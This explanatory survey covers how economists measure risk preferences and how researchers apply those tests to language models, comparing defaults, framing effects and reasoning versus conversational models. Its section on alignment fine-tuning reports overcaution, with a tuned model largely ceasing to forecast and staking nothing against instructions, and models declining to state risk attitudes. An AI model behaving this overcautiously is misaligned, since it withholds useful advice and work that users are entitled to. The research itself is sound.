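# Risk preferences of language models and how well they follow a user's risk tolerance

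## Risk preferences and how they are measured

People ask language models for advice on savings, jobs and health, and some now let models spend and invest for them. These tasks involve risk, and people differ in how much they want to take. Economists and psychologists have measured those differences for decades with lotteries and questionnaires. Researchers now give language models the same tests to find out how much risk a model takes when it has no description of a user, and whether it will take the amount of risk that a particular user wants.

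A user might tell an assistant that she is cautious and ask it to choose for her between $8 for certain and a coin flip that pays $20 or nothing. The $8 looks like the cautious choice. The right choice is less clear if the sure payment drops to $6 or $3, and hardly anyone is cautious enough to prefer ten cents to the coin flip. She has said that she is cautious, but not how cautious. Checking whether the assistant did what she wanted requires measuring her caution and the assistant's choices on the same scale.

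### From choices to a number

The coin flip is a lottery, meaning an option with stated payoffs and stated probabilities. Its expected value is its average payoff, weighted by probability: 0.5 × $20 + 0.5 × $0 = $10. Its certainty equivalent is the sure payment that a chooser finds exactly as good as the lottery, and it varies by chooser. Someone who would swap the coin flip for $7, but not for a cent less, has a certainty equivalent of $7. The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent, here $3. It is the average winnings that the chooser gives up to avoid the risk. A chooser is risk averse if the premium is positive, risk neutral if it is zero, and risk seeking if it is negative.

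A risk premium in dollars describes one lottery only. To carry the measurement over to other lotteries, economists usually assume a utility function, a formula for how much a sum of money is worth to the chooser, and suppose that the chooser picks the option with the highest average utility. The most common formula has constant relative risk aversion (CRRA):

u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r), or u(x) = ln x when r = 1.

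Here x is the payoff and r is the coefficient of risk aversion. An r of zero means risk neutrality, a positive r means risk aversion and a negative r means risk seeking. With r = 0.5, the formula reduces to the square root of x, apart from a constant factor that doesn't affect choices. The utility of $20 is then √20, about 4.47, and the utility of $0 is 0, so the coin flip has an average utility of about 2.24. A sure $5 has the same utility, since √5 is also about 2.24, so a chooser with square-root utility values the coin flip at $5, half its expected value.

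For this lottery, the certainty equivalent is $20 × 0.5^(1/(1 − r)) when r is below 1. A chooser with r = 0.2 values the coin flip at about $8.41 and would turn down the $8, despite being risk averse too. If the assistant takes the $8, an observer learns only that it chose as someone with an r above about 0.24 would. A user with r = 0.5 values the flip at $5, so an assistant that would also have accepted $3 has moved toward her preferences but become more risk averse than she is. One choice also cannot show whether the assistant would choose the same way at the fiftieth decision, after a run of losses.

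"Constant relative" means that the certainty equivalent grows in proportion to the prizes. If every prize is ten times larger, the certainty equivalent is too, so a 50% chance of $200 is worth $50 to the square-root chooser. When r is 1 or more, the utility of receiving nothing is minus infinity, so any lottery with some chance of paying nothing is worthless. A test meant to detect strong risk aversion therefore needs a worst payoff above zero.

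### Losses and long odds

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman built prospect theory around two regularities in people's choices that CRRA leaves out. Loss aversion means that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. Probability weighting means that people act as if small chances were larger than they are, and as if moderate and high chances were smaller. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, had 25 graduate students choose between lotteries and sure amounts. The median student valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14, almost three times its expected value, and a 95% chance at only $78. The students thus sought risk when the chance of a gain was small and avoided it when the chance was large. With losses they did the reverse, and would pay $8 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100 but no more than $84 to avoid a 95% chance. To accept a coin flip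 that could lose them $100, they wanted a possible win of about $202. The median loss-aversion coefficient, the factor by which losses outweigh gains, was 2.25. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and got a mean of 1.955, somewhat below the 1992 figure.

The choice of theory matters when designing a test because two theories can agree on one lottery and disagree on another. A 50% chance of $20 is worth about $7.48 under Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates and $7.43 under CRRA with r = 0.3, so an experimenter who used only that lottery could not tell which theory better described a chooser. If the chance of winning falls to 5%, the values are about $2.00 and $0.28, and only a chooser described by the first theory would pay the lottery's expected value of $1. Calling a person or a model "risk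 averse" is therefore incomplete without specifying the probabilities and whether losses were possible.

### The instruments

Stating a certainty equivalent directly is possible but hard, so experimenters usually infer it from a series of easier choices. In a multiple price list, people choose between a fixed lottery and a sure payment that rises with each row. For example, the lottery might be a 50% chance of $20, and the sure payment might rise from $0 to $20 in $1 steps. Most people choose the lottery at first and change to the sure payment at some row, called the switch point. Someone who refuses $5 and accepts $6 has a certainty equivalent between the two, which under CRRA puts r between about 0.42 and 0.50. If someone switches to the sure payment, goes back to the lottery and then switches again, no single certainty equivalent fits their answers.

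In the best-known variant, both options are lotteries. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave 212 people, mostly students, ten choices between a safer option A, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier option B, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The better payoff of each option has a 10% chance in the first row, a 20% chance in the second, and so on until it is certain in the tenth. A risk-neutral chooser picks the option with the higher expected value, which is A in the first four rows and B from the fifth row on. A's expected value is 16 cents higher in the fourth row, and B's is 18 cents higher in the fifth. A chooser with square-root utility picks A in the first six rows. The number of safe choices gives a range for r. Holt and Laury ran the test with these small stakes and then with stakes at least twenty times as large, using both hypothetical and cash versions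 of the larger stakes.

| Safe choices | Implied r | Small stakes, paid | 20 times larger, hypothetical | 20 times larger, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | below −0.95 | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| 2 | −0.95 to −0.49 | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | −0.49 to −0.15 | 6% | 8% | 4% |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 26% | 29% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 26% | 16% | 19% |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 13% | 9% | 22% |
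| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | 3% | 3% | 11% |
| 9–10 | above 1.37 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

About two thirds of the subjects were risk averse even when the largest prize was under four dollars. Larger stakes made them much more risk averse, but only when the money was real. In the sessions with the highest stakes, ninety times the original, 18 people made an average of 7.2 safe choices for cash and 5.3 for hypothetical money. Under CRRA, changing the scale of the stakes should not have affected their choices, so the real-money results are evidence that the formula does not describe people well over a wide range of stakes, even if it fits well at any one level.

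Holt and Laury's subjects underestimated how much risk they would avoid when the stakes were real cash. This matters for interpreting tests of language models, because a model keeps no winnings and every stake in its prompt is therefore hypothetical. There is no obvious way to run the paid version on a model.

Risk preferences can also be measured with questionnaires, in which respondents describe themselves. The most common one in work on language models is the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale, or DOSPERT. *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations* (Blais and Weber, 2006) shortened it to 30 activities in five areas of life: ethical, financial, health and safety, social, and recreational. Respondents rate how likely they would be to do each activity, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). The activities include taking a weekend skydiving class, having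 unprotected sex, having an affair with a married person, and putting 10% of one's annual income into a new business. The score for each area is the sum of its ratings.

Blais and Weber kept the five areas separate because, among their 359 respondents, the same person's answers varied across areas about seven times as much as average answers varied between people. For example, someone who skydives may keep all their spare money in a savings account. A second set of ratings, of how risky each activity seems, helps explain this variation, since two people with the same taste for danger can behave differently if one of them sees less danger. A single DOSPERT total hides both the variation across areas and the differences in perceived risk, which limits what a study can conclude when it uses one to rank models.

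Investment questions are closer to what a financial adviser does. In the investment game introduced by the economists Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters in 1997, a player receives a sum of money, decides how much to stake on a risky investment and keeps the rest. Suppose the sum is $100 and the stake has an even chance of being multiplied by 2.5 or lost. The investment makes money on average, so a risk-neutral player stakes everything. A CRRA player with r = 0.5 does best by staking a third, and one with r = 1 by staking a sixth. A single answer gives an estimate of r instead of a range, but it doesn't distinguish risk neutrality from risk seeking, since both lead a player to stake the full $100. Other studies ask for a split between stocks and bonds or a choice among funds, where the answers depend on beliefs about markets as well as on risk attitude.

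### How well the instruments agree in people

People who appear bold on one of these instruments mostly do not appear bold on the others, which suggests that the instruments do not all measure one underlying trait. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) reports results from 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin who completed 39 measures in a day of testing. The measures included self-report scales such as DOSPERT, behavioural tasks such as lotteries and price lists, and questions about actual habits such as smoking and gambling. The average correlation between a self-report scale and a behavioural task was 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Self-report scales correlated with one another at 0.20 on average, and behavioural tasks at only 0.08. Ranking people by their results across the behavioural tasks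 gave almost the same spread as ranking them at random. *The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) compared six behavioural methods in a sample of the same size and also found that people's risk preferences were inconsistent across methods.

Noise explains part of the gap. When 109 of the participants were retested six months later, their self-reports correlated with their earlier answers at 0.68 on average, compared with 0.46 for the behavioural tasks. But the gap remained after Frey and colleagues corrected for unreliable measurement. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity…* (2025), a much larger synthesis covering 358 measures of risk preference from long-running surveys, also found weak agreement, with an average correlation of around 0.1 or lower between measures of different kinds. Differences in reliability accounted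 for less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed.

Self-reports predicted what people said they did better than behavioural tasks, with an average correlation of 0.13 against 0.03, although economists have traditionally trusted the lotteries more because they involve real money. Both correlations are small, and the comparison somewhat favours the questionnaires because the habits were self-reported too. Frey and colleagues suggest that people answer a question about their willingness to take risks by recalling episodes from their own lives, whereas each laboratory task has its own format and encourages its own strategy. They also found a general factor of risk preference, shared by the self-reports and the habits, that was very stable over six months (a correlation of 0.85) but explained almost nothing about behaviour in the lotteries.

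The disagreement matters in practice because the law requires financial companies to assess clients before selling them certain products, and companies often use self-report questions to do so. The answers describe a client's risk tolerance, which is how much risk she says she is willing to take. This is separate from how much loss she could bear given her income and savings.

Language models should be judged against the human results. If a model's lottery score fails to predict the advice it gives, that is roughly what one would expect of a person, and it doesn't indicate a defect specific to machines. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) tested 54 models in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* and found a similar split between surveys and lotteries. The human results also make it unwise to call a model generally risk-seeking or risk-averse based on one task.

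### Putting the tests to a language model

A prompt is the text a model receives, and a system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer places before the conversation. A persona is a character or set of traits the model is told to adopt, such as "a retired teacher who dislikes losing money". Models produce text by drawing one word or part of a word at a time from a list of candidates, each with a probability. The sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely candidate, while at 1 it follows the probabilities unchanged. In a reasoning mode, the model works through a problem at length before it answers. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model itself, so that its behaviour shifts without special instructions in the prompt. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions through tools, such as a brokerage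 account, and sees the results as it goes.

Experimenters can ask a model the same question thousands of times, each time in a fresh conversation with no memory of the last, which they can't do with people. For their price lists, Fish and colleagues gave each model one row at a time, worded as a request for advice from someone with two offers of money. They repeated every row at least ten times and swapped the order of the options in half of the repetitions, so that a tendency to pick the first option would not be mistaken for a risk preference. They left the temperature at each model's default and generally set reasoning to a medium level.

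*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) goes further in treating a model's risk preference as a matter of probabilities. Zhu and colleagues set the temperature to 1 and had Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model from Google, choose between two lotteries over $0, $50 and $100. After each choice, a random new lottery replaced the rejected one, for 3,000 choices in all. Lotteries that the model favours appear more often in such a chain, so the record of its choices maps its preferences. Asking the same model to state its certainty equivalents produced a visibly coarser map, which shows that the measured preference depends on the method even within one model.

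None of these procedures assumes that a model wants money or fears losing it. Blais and Weber write that, in the economic theory behind these tests, risk attitude is "nothing more than a descriptive label" for the curvature of a utility function. Saying that a model has an r of 0.5 on some set of lotteries means that it chooses roughly like someone who maximises the average square root of the payoff. This claim can be wrong, and it is useful if it predicts choices that the researcher has not yet seen. An r value is not worth reporting for a model whose choice flips when the options change places, or which accepts $5 for a lottery and then refuses $6 for the same one. Fish and colleagues screened their 54 models for competence and consistency, using deliberately lenient cutoffs, and kept 29.

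Even when a model passes such a screen, the cause of its choices remains unclear. A model that recommends the sure $8 may have picked up a cautious habit in training, or it may be guessing at what this user would like to hear. Researchers can partly distinguish these explanations by changing the description of the user and checking whether the choices change. Survey answers need the same care. When Fish and colleagues asked models how likely they would be to take a skydiving class, xAI's Grok 4.20 answered 6 out of 7. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Terra answered 3, after a disclaimer that it had no personal preferences and could not take classes. Neither model can take the class, but the difference in their answers may still predict differences in how they advise people.

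When lotteries are used to measure risk preferences, the most likely mistake is to conclude that a model is risk neutral when it is only calculating expected value. Fish and colleagues first used prizes of $10, small enough that they could pay human participants, and found that models often treated the question as a math problem and picked the option with the higher expected value. The most common score among the models was the one this rule produces. Clear differences between models appeared only when the prizes rose to $1,000 or more.

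## What models choose when no user is described

A model's default risk attitude is the one it shows when it chooses between options in a lottery without a description of the user. Measuring this attitude takes some care, because a model can also give answers that don't reflect any attitude to risk.

*How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024) asked 30 models whether they were risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. Models often declined, replying that they were only AI language models, so the researchers asked for each model's attitude "as an investor but not a language model Assistant". That wording got more answers, but it also gave the models a role to play. In an investment task in the same study, the researchers replaced each refusal with the model's average stake. Counting refusals as stakes of zero would have been worse, because models that refused would have looked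 extremely cautious.

Noise is harder to see because a model that picks at random between a safe and a risky option takes the risk half the time, so its average looks like moderation. Ouyang and colleagues excluded many small models that kept choosing the last option on the list, whatever it was, but some faulty answers remained. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), the expanded version of the study, reports that Yi 6B, a small Chinese model, staked an average of $7.48 out of $10, with a standard deviation of $6.46. Stakes between $0 and $10 cannot vary that much around that average, so some of the model's answers must have fallen outside that range.

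A model that compares expected values can appear risk neutral or mildly risk averse. In one task of the 2025 study, models chose among six options, each with an even chance of a low or a high payoff. Option A paid 28 either way, B paid 24 or 36, and so on up to F, which paid 2 or 70. The prompt also gave each option's expected return and standard deviation. Meta's Llama 3 70B chose E in all 100 runs. E and F share the highest expected return, but E has the smaller spread, so a model could arrive at E by picking the highest printed return and breaking the tie with the lower standard deviation. In another task, which didn't print an expected return, the same model staked an average of only $4.06 out of $10 on a bet.

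### Early results

The first tests used models that hardly anyone would consult today. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 more than 13,000 choices between two gambles. Only the largest of its four versions did better than chance, and it still did worse than people. They also tested for six biases that Kahneman and Tversky documented in people, and found three. GPT-3 preferred guaranteed outcomes even when their expected value was slightly lower (the certainty effect), chose differently depending on whether the problem mentioned gains or losses, and responded more to the difference between a 1% and a 2% chance than to that between 41% and 42%. The problems used to show these biases are famous, so GPT-3 may have been repeating answers from its training data.

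A year later, in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 Turbo make 25 decisions about how to divide 100 points between two assets whose prices changed each time. Only one asset would pay out, and each had an equal chance of being that one. A very risk-averse investor buys similar amounts of both assets, while a risk-neutral one puts everything into the cheaper. They repeated the series 100 times, and in 95 of them the model's choices were perfectly consistent with maximizing some utility function. The model's estimated coefficient of risk aversion was about 0.51, compared with 0.67 for people in a parallel experiment. However, the people also gave extra weight to the better outcome, so they took more risk than their coefficient suggests.

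These numbers come from prompts that quoted prices in units per point. When the prompt quoted points per unit instead, the model's choices became so inconsistent that Chen and colleagues did not estimate preferences from them. Their system prompt also told the model to act as "a human decision maker", so the numbers describe how GPT-3.5 behaved when playing an unspecified person, which is close to its default behavior but not quite the same.

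Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, gave nine models an adapted version of Tversky and Kahneman's certainty-equivalent experiment. Seven failed a competence test that required them to switch between the lottery and the sure payment in an orderly way. The two that passed, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, were less risk averse than people when only gains were possible, and they neither overweighted nor underweighted the stated chances of a gain. With losses, GPT-4 Turbo sought risk, as people do, and GPT-4 avoided it. GPT-4o, the next model in the series, also sought risk with losses, and *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) reports that no personality prompt made it risk averse there. A risk attitude measured in one model may therefore not carry over to its successor from the same company.

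Mei and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, compared versions of ChatGPT with tens of thousands of people who had played the same games. They measured risk aversion with the Bomb Risk Game, in which a player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open, earns a fixed sum for each and loses everything if one of them holds the bomb. Opening 50 boxes gives the highest expected winnings, but 50 is also the middle of the range, and Chen and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 chose the midpoint when a format was unfamiliar. A model that opens 50 boxes could therefore be risk neutral, calculating the expected winnings or simply picking the middle number.

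*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that reasoning and conversational models differ in their risky choices, so results from early chatbots may not apply to models that work through a problem before answering. Rong, Huang and colleagues wrote in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (July 2026) that it was still unclear whether models combine lasting risk preferences with adjustment to context, as people do.

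### Fifty models and five tasks

In the 2024 version of the study by Ouyang and colleagues, models described their own attitude to risk, then decided how much of $10 to stake on a bet with a 50% chance of doubling the stake and a 50% chance of losing it. Average stakes ranged from $0.71 for Meta's Llama 2 70B to $10 for baichuan-vicuna-7b, a small open model that staked the full amount every time. Because the bet has an expected gain of zero, under CRRA any risk-averse chooser should stake nothing and any risk-seeking chooser should stake everything, so an average of $4, for example, can't be converted into a risk-aversion coefficient.

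By December 2025, the study by Ouyang and colleagues covered 50 models, which they had accessed around the start of that year. Many were small open models, but the set also included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model answered five questions 100 times. It described its attitude to risk, rated its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, chose how much of $10 to bet, picked one of the six options A to F, and divided money between a stock index fund and a Treasury bond on a scale from 0 (no stocks) to 10 (only stocks). In most of their answers, excluding refusals, 23 models called themselves risk-averse, 18 risk-neutral and five risk-loving. The other four had no majority answer.

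| Model | Usual self-description | Willingness, 0–10 | Stake out of $10 | Option, 1 (A) to 6 (F) | Stocks, 0–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | neutral (88%) | 5.30 | 9.56 | 2.71 | 6.87 |
| Claude 3 Opus | averse (95%) | 4.08 | 4.94 | 4.04 | 4.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | averse (100%) | 7.00 | 4.44 | 2.00 | 7.00 |
| GPT-4o | neutral (99%) | 5.86 | 3.39 | 2.73 | 6.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | averse (100%) | 7.00 | 0.00 | 1.53 | 2.75 |
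| Mistral 7B v0.1 | neutral (54%) | 6.28 | 5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | averse (100%) | 7.33 | 2.73 | 4.93 | 5.11 |
| Zephyr 7B | averse (99%) | 8.11 | 3.62 | 3.02 | 6.06 |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that each model has a "remarkably stable" risk persona. Their best evidence is that multiplying the stakes changed the ranking of models little. In the stock and bond task, the original ranking explained 73% of the variation in ranks at ten times the stakes and 95% at a hundred times. In the other two money tasks, it explained between 45% and 64%. Models' self-descriptions also partly predicted how willing they said they were to take risks. A model that always called itself risk-loving rated its willingness about 3.8 points higher than one that always called itself neutral.

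Individual models' results look less consistent. Zephyr rated its willingness to take risks highest of all 50 models but called itself risk-averse 99% of the time. Nine models rated themselves exactly 7 in every run, including some that always called themselves risk-averse, some always risk-neutral and some always risk-loving, so 7 looks like their stock reply to rating questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet staked almost twice as much as Claude 3 Opus but chose safer options from the list of six. Some entries may be mistakes, since two Llama 3.2 models have identical averages and standard deviations on three of the tasks.

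The wording of the bet is also ambiguous. The model had a 67% chance of losing its stake and a 33% chance of winning "two and a half times the amount you bet". If the winner also gets the stake back, each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral model should stake all $10. If the winner receives only two and a half times the stake, each dollar loses 17.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral model should stake nothing. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview staked $4.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $4.85. Because stakes could only range from zero to $10, a spread that wide means nearly all of its answers were close to one of those limits, as we would expect if the model calculated the expected value but interpreted the payoff differently from one answer to the next. Its average stake suggests moderate risk aversion, but its individual answers do not.

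### Does alignment training cause caution?

Alignment training teaches a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues argue that it also makes models avoid risk. They first compared their ranking of models by risk-taking with a safety ranking from the company Enkrypt AI, and found that safer models tended to be more cautious, but the link was weak. The safety ranking explained about 9% of the variation in the willingness ratings and 8% in the stock and bond task. Models that differ in safety also differ in many other ways.

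Ouyang and colleagues then fine-tuned five models on 178 example conversations from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models. Each conversation pairs a good reply with a bad one. If a user asks how to build a bomb, for example, the good reply declines and the bad one gives instructions. Most of the detailed results come from Mistral 7B v0.1, which had the weakest safeguards. They tuned separate copies for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty, and a fourth for all three together. They then repeated the risk tasks, first with no instruction about risk and then with a system prompt that called the model a "risk-loving" agent.

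| Version of Mistral | Willingness, 0–10 | Stake out of $10 | Option, 1–6 | Stocks, 0–10 | Stake when told to be risk-loving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 6.28 | 5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 | 8.76 |
| Harmless | 6.27 | 3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 | 9.00 |
| Helpful | 7.02 | 4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 | 8.62 |
| Honest | 6.03 | 3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 | 4.01 |
| All three | 4.05 | 1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 | 0.00 |

The copy with all three kinds of tuning took less risk on every task, while the other copies had mixed results. The helpful copy rated itself as more willing to take risks than the original and put more money into stocks, and the honest copy also bought more stocks. All four tuned copies called themselves risk-averse in 100 out of 100 answers, even the two that bought more stocks. It is unclear how much tuning changed these self-descriptions, because the untuned Mistral called itself risk-loving in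 4% of its answers in the survey of 50 models but in 61% in the results of the experiment.

For their headline estimate, Ouyang and colleagues scored all five models on questions about harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty before and after the full tuning. Averaged over the three subjects, Mistral's share of correct answers rose by about 47 percentage points, Llama 3.1 8B's by 37, Qwen 2.5 1.5B's by 20 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 11, while GPT-4o's fell by two from 94%. The models whose scores rose most also tended to become the most cautious. A rise of ten percentage points in the ethics score went with a stake about $0.81 lower and a stock score about 0.26 lower. The paper reports this as a fall in risk appetite of "two to eight percent", which is a percentage of the whole ten-point scale. A fall of $0.81 is 14% of the $5.65 that Mistral staked before tuning. The regressions use more than 2,000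 answers for each task, but each model contributes only one change in ethics score, so the slope depends on five data points.

Several findings suggest that the tuning itself made the models more cautious. The slope is negative on all four tasks for which the researchers could score risk-taking. Tuning for helpfulness or honesty also made Mistral more cautious on some tasks, even though the word "risk" appears only in some of the harmlessness examples. General abilities mostly held steady, which suggests that the tuning did not simply damage the models.

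Mistral is the exception, and it also had the largest rise in ethics score. Its score on a test of recognising sentiment fell from 70% to 17%, and its score on riddles fell from 33% to 10%. The fully tuned copy staked $1.05 with no instruction and nothing when told to love risk. A cautious investor might ignore that instruction but would have no reason to become more cautious because of it. The honest copy chose option B in every run, at all three stake sizes and under every instruction. Under CRRA, B is the best choice only for someone with an r between about 1.2 and 3.5, which would make this copy more cautious than most of Holt and Laury's subjects. It may instead have learned to answer "B" whatever the option was. Ouyang and colleagues describe shuffling the options only for the self-description question, so their results cannot rule this out.

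Ouyang and colleagues did not test copies of the models tuned on 178 ordinary conversations, about cooking for example. If those copies also became cautious, the ethical content would not be the cause. The pattern across the five models doesn't settle this, because a small model with weak safeguards may change more than GPT-4o under any fine-tuning. Commercial developers also train on far more data and in more stages, including reinforcement learning from human ratings. A more direct test would compare the same model before and after its developer's own training. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) addresses this question by fitting utility functions at different stages. The experiment by Ouyang and colleagues shows that a small amount of ethical fine-tuning can push some models toward safer answers, but it is weak evidence that alignment training explains the defaults of commercial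 assistants, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average stake of $9.56.

### What caution costs

Ouyang and colleagues worry that cautious models will lead companies to invest too little. To test this, they had the versions of Mistral read transcripts of large American companies' earnings calls from 2015 to 2019 and predict how each company's capital spending would change over the next year. A score of 1 meant a substantial increase and −1 a substantial decrease. The average was 0.124 for the original, between 0.009 and 0.050 for the copies tuned for one quality, and 0.001 for the copy tuned for all three. That last copy's scores had no significant relation to what the companies later spent.

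Caution is a poor description of this result. "No change" and "no information is provided" both counted as zero, and at least half of the fully tuned copy's scores were zero. The copy had mostly stopped making forecasts, rather than making pessimistic ones. Scores from the copies tuned for a single quality had a stronger statistical relation to later spending than the original's scores did, so some tuning appears to have helped. The benefit was tiny, since adding any of the scores left the share of variation explained at 87.3%, to one decimal place.

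The concern about excessive caution does not depend on this test. *Position: The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) argues that overly cautious answers to health questions are themselves dangerous. In finance, an assistant that keeps a young saver's pension in cash for thirty years may cost her a great deal without ever causing a visible loss.

There is also a good argument for caution when an assistant knows nothing about its user, because taking too much risk can cost the user far more than taking too little. In the earlier $100 investment game, staking everything gives a risk-neutral user an expected $125, while staking a sixth is worth as much as a sure $102 to a user with an r of 1. If the assistant stakes only a sixth for the risk-neutral user, her expected total falls to $104, a loss of $21. If it stakes everything for the user with an r of 1, she has an even chance of ending up with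 nothing. Under her utility function, that makes the gamble worth $0, so she loses the full $102.

This argument assumes that the $100 is all she has. If she has another $1,000 in savings and cares about her total wealth, a sixth of that total is more than $100, so she too should stake the full $100. Caution on behalf of an unknown user therefore makes sense for decisions that could ruin someone, but much less sense for small ones. A default that avoids risk to the same degree everywhere, as CRRA applied to each prize in isolation would, is too cautious about small decisions. The assistant could ask about the user's finances, but *Position: The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* opposes giving AI providers people's financial, criminal and mental health details, for reasons of privacy and autonomy.

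### When the user says nothing

Someone who asks where to put her savings may not mention risk, and the amount of risk in the advice then depends on the model's default. In the survey of 50 models, every model received the same descriptions of the two assets in the stock and bond question. Claude 3 Opus gave an average answer of 4.76 out of 10, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 7.22. The same user would have had just under half of her money in stocks if she followed Claude 3 Opus's advice and almost three quarters if she followed GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

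A provider can also change a model's default attitude to risk without telling the user. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral 7B, the average stake on the same bet fell from $5.65 to $2.73. Ouyang and colleagues warn that a company that bases its decisions on one model's risk attitude could find them unsuitable after an unannounced update. An individual user would be even less likely to notice the change, because she sees a single recommendation rather than an average over a hundred runs.

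## How wording and presentation change the choices

A model's average choice describes its attitude to risk only if the average stays the same when the question is reworded. A consistent chooser gives the same answer to the same lottery when only irrelevant features of the question change. But it is often hard to tell which features are irrelevant, and some answers that look inconsistent are sensible because the new wording changed the meaning of the question.

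The slides for *Mind the (DH) Gap!* give the example of a choice between $3.50 for certain and an 80% chance of $5. The gamble's expected value is $4, so a risk-neutral chooser takes it. A chooser with square-root utility values it at $3.20 and takes the $3.50. Either answer is fine, but a model should not show an order effect, where its answer changes depending on whether the user lists the gamble first or second.

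The user can also describe the same choice in terms of losses. Suppose she has just received $5 and must either give back $1.50 for certain or accept a 20% chance of giving back all $5. She still ends up with $3.50 for certain or an 80% chance of $5. A model shows a framing effect if it takes the sure option in the first version and gambles in the second, because the outcomes are the same in both.

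A third version replaces the odds with a record of past payoffs: 5, 0, 5, 5, 5 for the gamble, and 3.5 five times for the sure option. The record is consistent with an 80% chance of winning but doesn't prove it. A gamble with an 80% chance wins exactly four times in five tries 41% of the time, and one with a 60% chance does so 26% of the time. At 60%, the gamble is worth $3 on average, less than the sure $3.50, so someone who takes it at stated odds of 80% could reasonably refuse it after seeing the record.

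Answers also vary by chance. If a model picks the gamble 60% of the time, it will pick it between four and eight times in about 90% of ten-run tests. So getting five gambles with one wording and seven with another is weak evidence that the wording mattered.

### Reasoning and conversational models

For *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (February 2026), Luise Ge, Yongyan Zhang and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik gave 20 models and 360 American adults three pairs of options. The first was a 33% chance of 100 or a 34% chance of 96, the second an 80% chance of 5,000 or a sure 3,500, and the third a 10% chance of 7 or a 20% chance of 4. Each pair also had a version with the same numbers as losses. Some prompts stated the odds, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn at random using those odds. The researchers also swapped the order of the options and asked for no explanation, one sentence or a brief mathematical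 explanation. Each model answered all 324 resulting questions ten times.

Ge and colleagues then measured how closely the models' choices correlated across the questions. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much like one another, with correlations above 0.8. So did four conversational models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Correlations between the two groups were typically 0.6 or lower. The reasoning models nearly always chose the option with the higher expected payoff, and the order of the options hardly affected them. Their choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of a chooser that always picks the higher expected payoff. For the conversational models, this correlation was below 0.5, and order affected their choices strongly. A user who mentions a savings account before shares could therefore get different advice from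 a conversational model than a user who mentions the shares first.

Neither group closely resembled people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42. People's choices were almost unrelated to expected payoff (a correlation of 0.14), partly because the researchers had picked pairs in which people tend not to choose the option with the higher expected payoff.

Ge and colleagues compared gains with losses by fitting a version of prospect theory with a separate "decisiveness" value for each. Decisiveness measures how reliably a chooser picks the option that the fitted formula rates higher. Zero means choosing at random, and the researchers capped the value at 1,000. At 100, a chooser picks the higher-rated option about 73% of the time when it is better by 1% of the largest payoff.

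| Chooser | Stated odds, gains | Stated odds, losses | Past payoffs, gains | Past payoffs, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (reasoning) | 1,000 | 802 | 460 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 832 | 711 | 1,000 | 346 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 815 | 857 | 147 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 221 | 244 | 4.81 | 23 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 181 | 149 | 11 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 42 | 2.61 | 14 |
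| GPT-4.1 | 205 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 39 |
| People | 96 | 0.01 | 7 | 7 |

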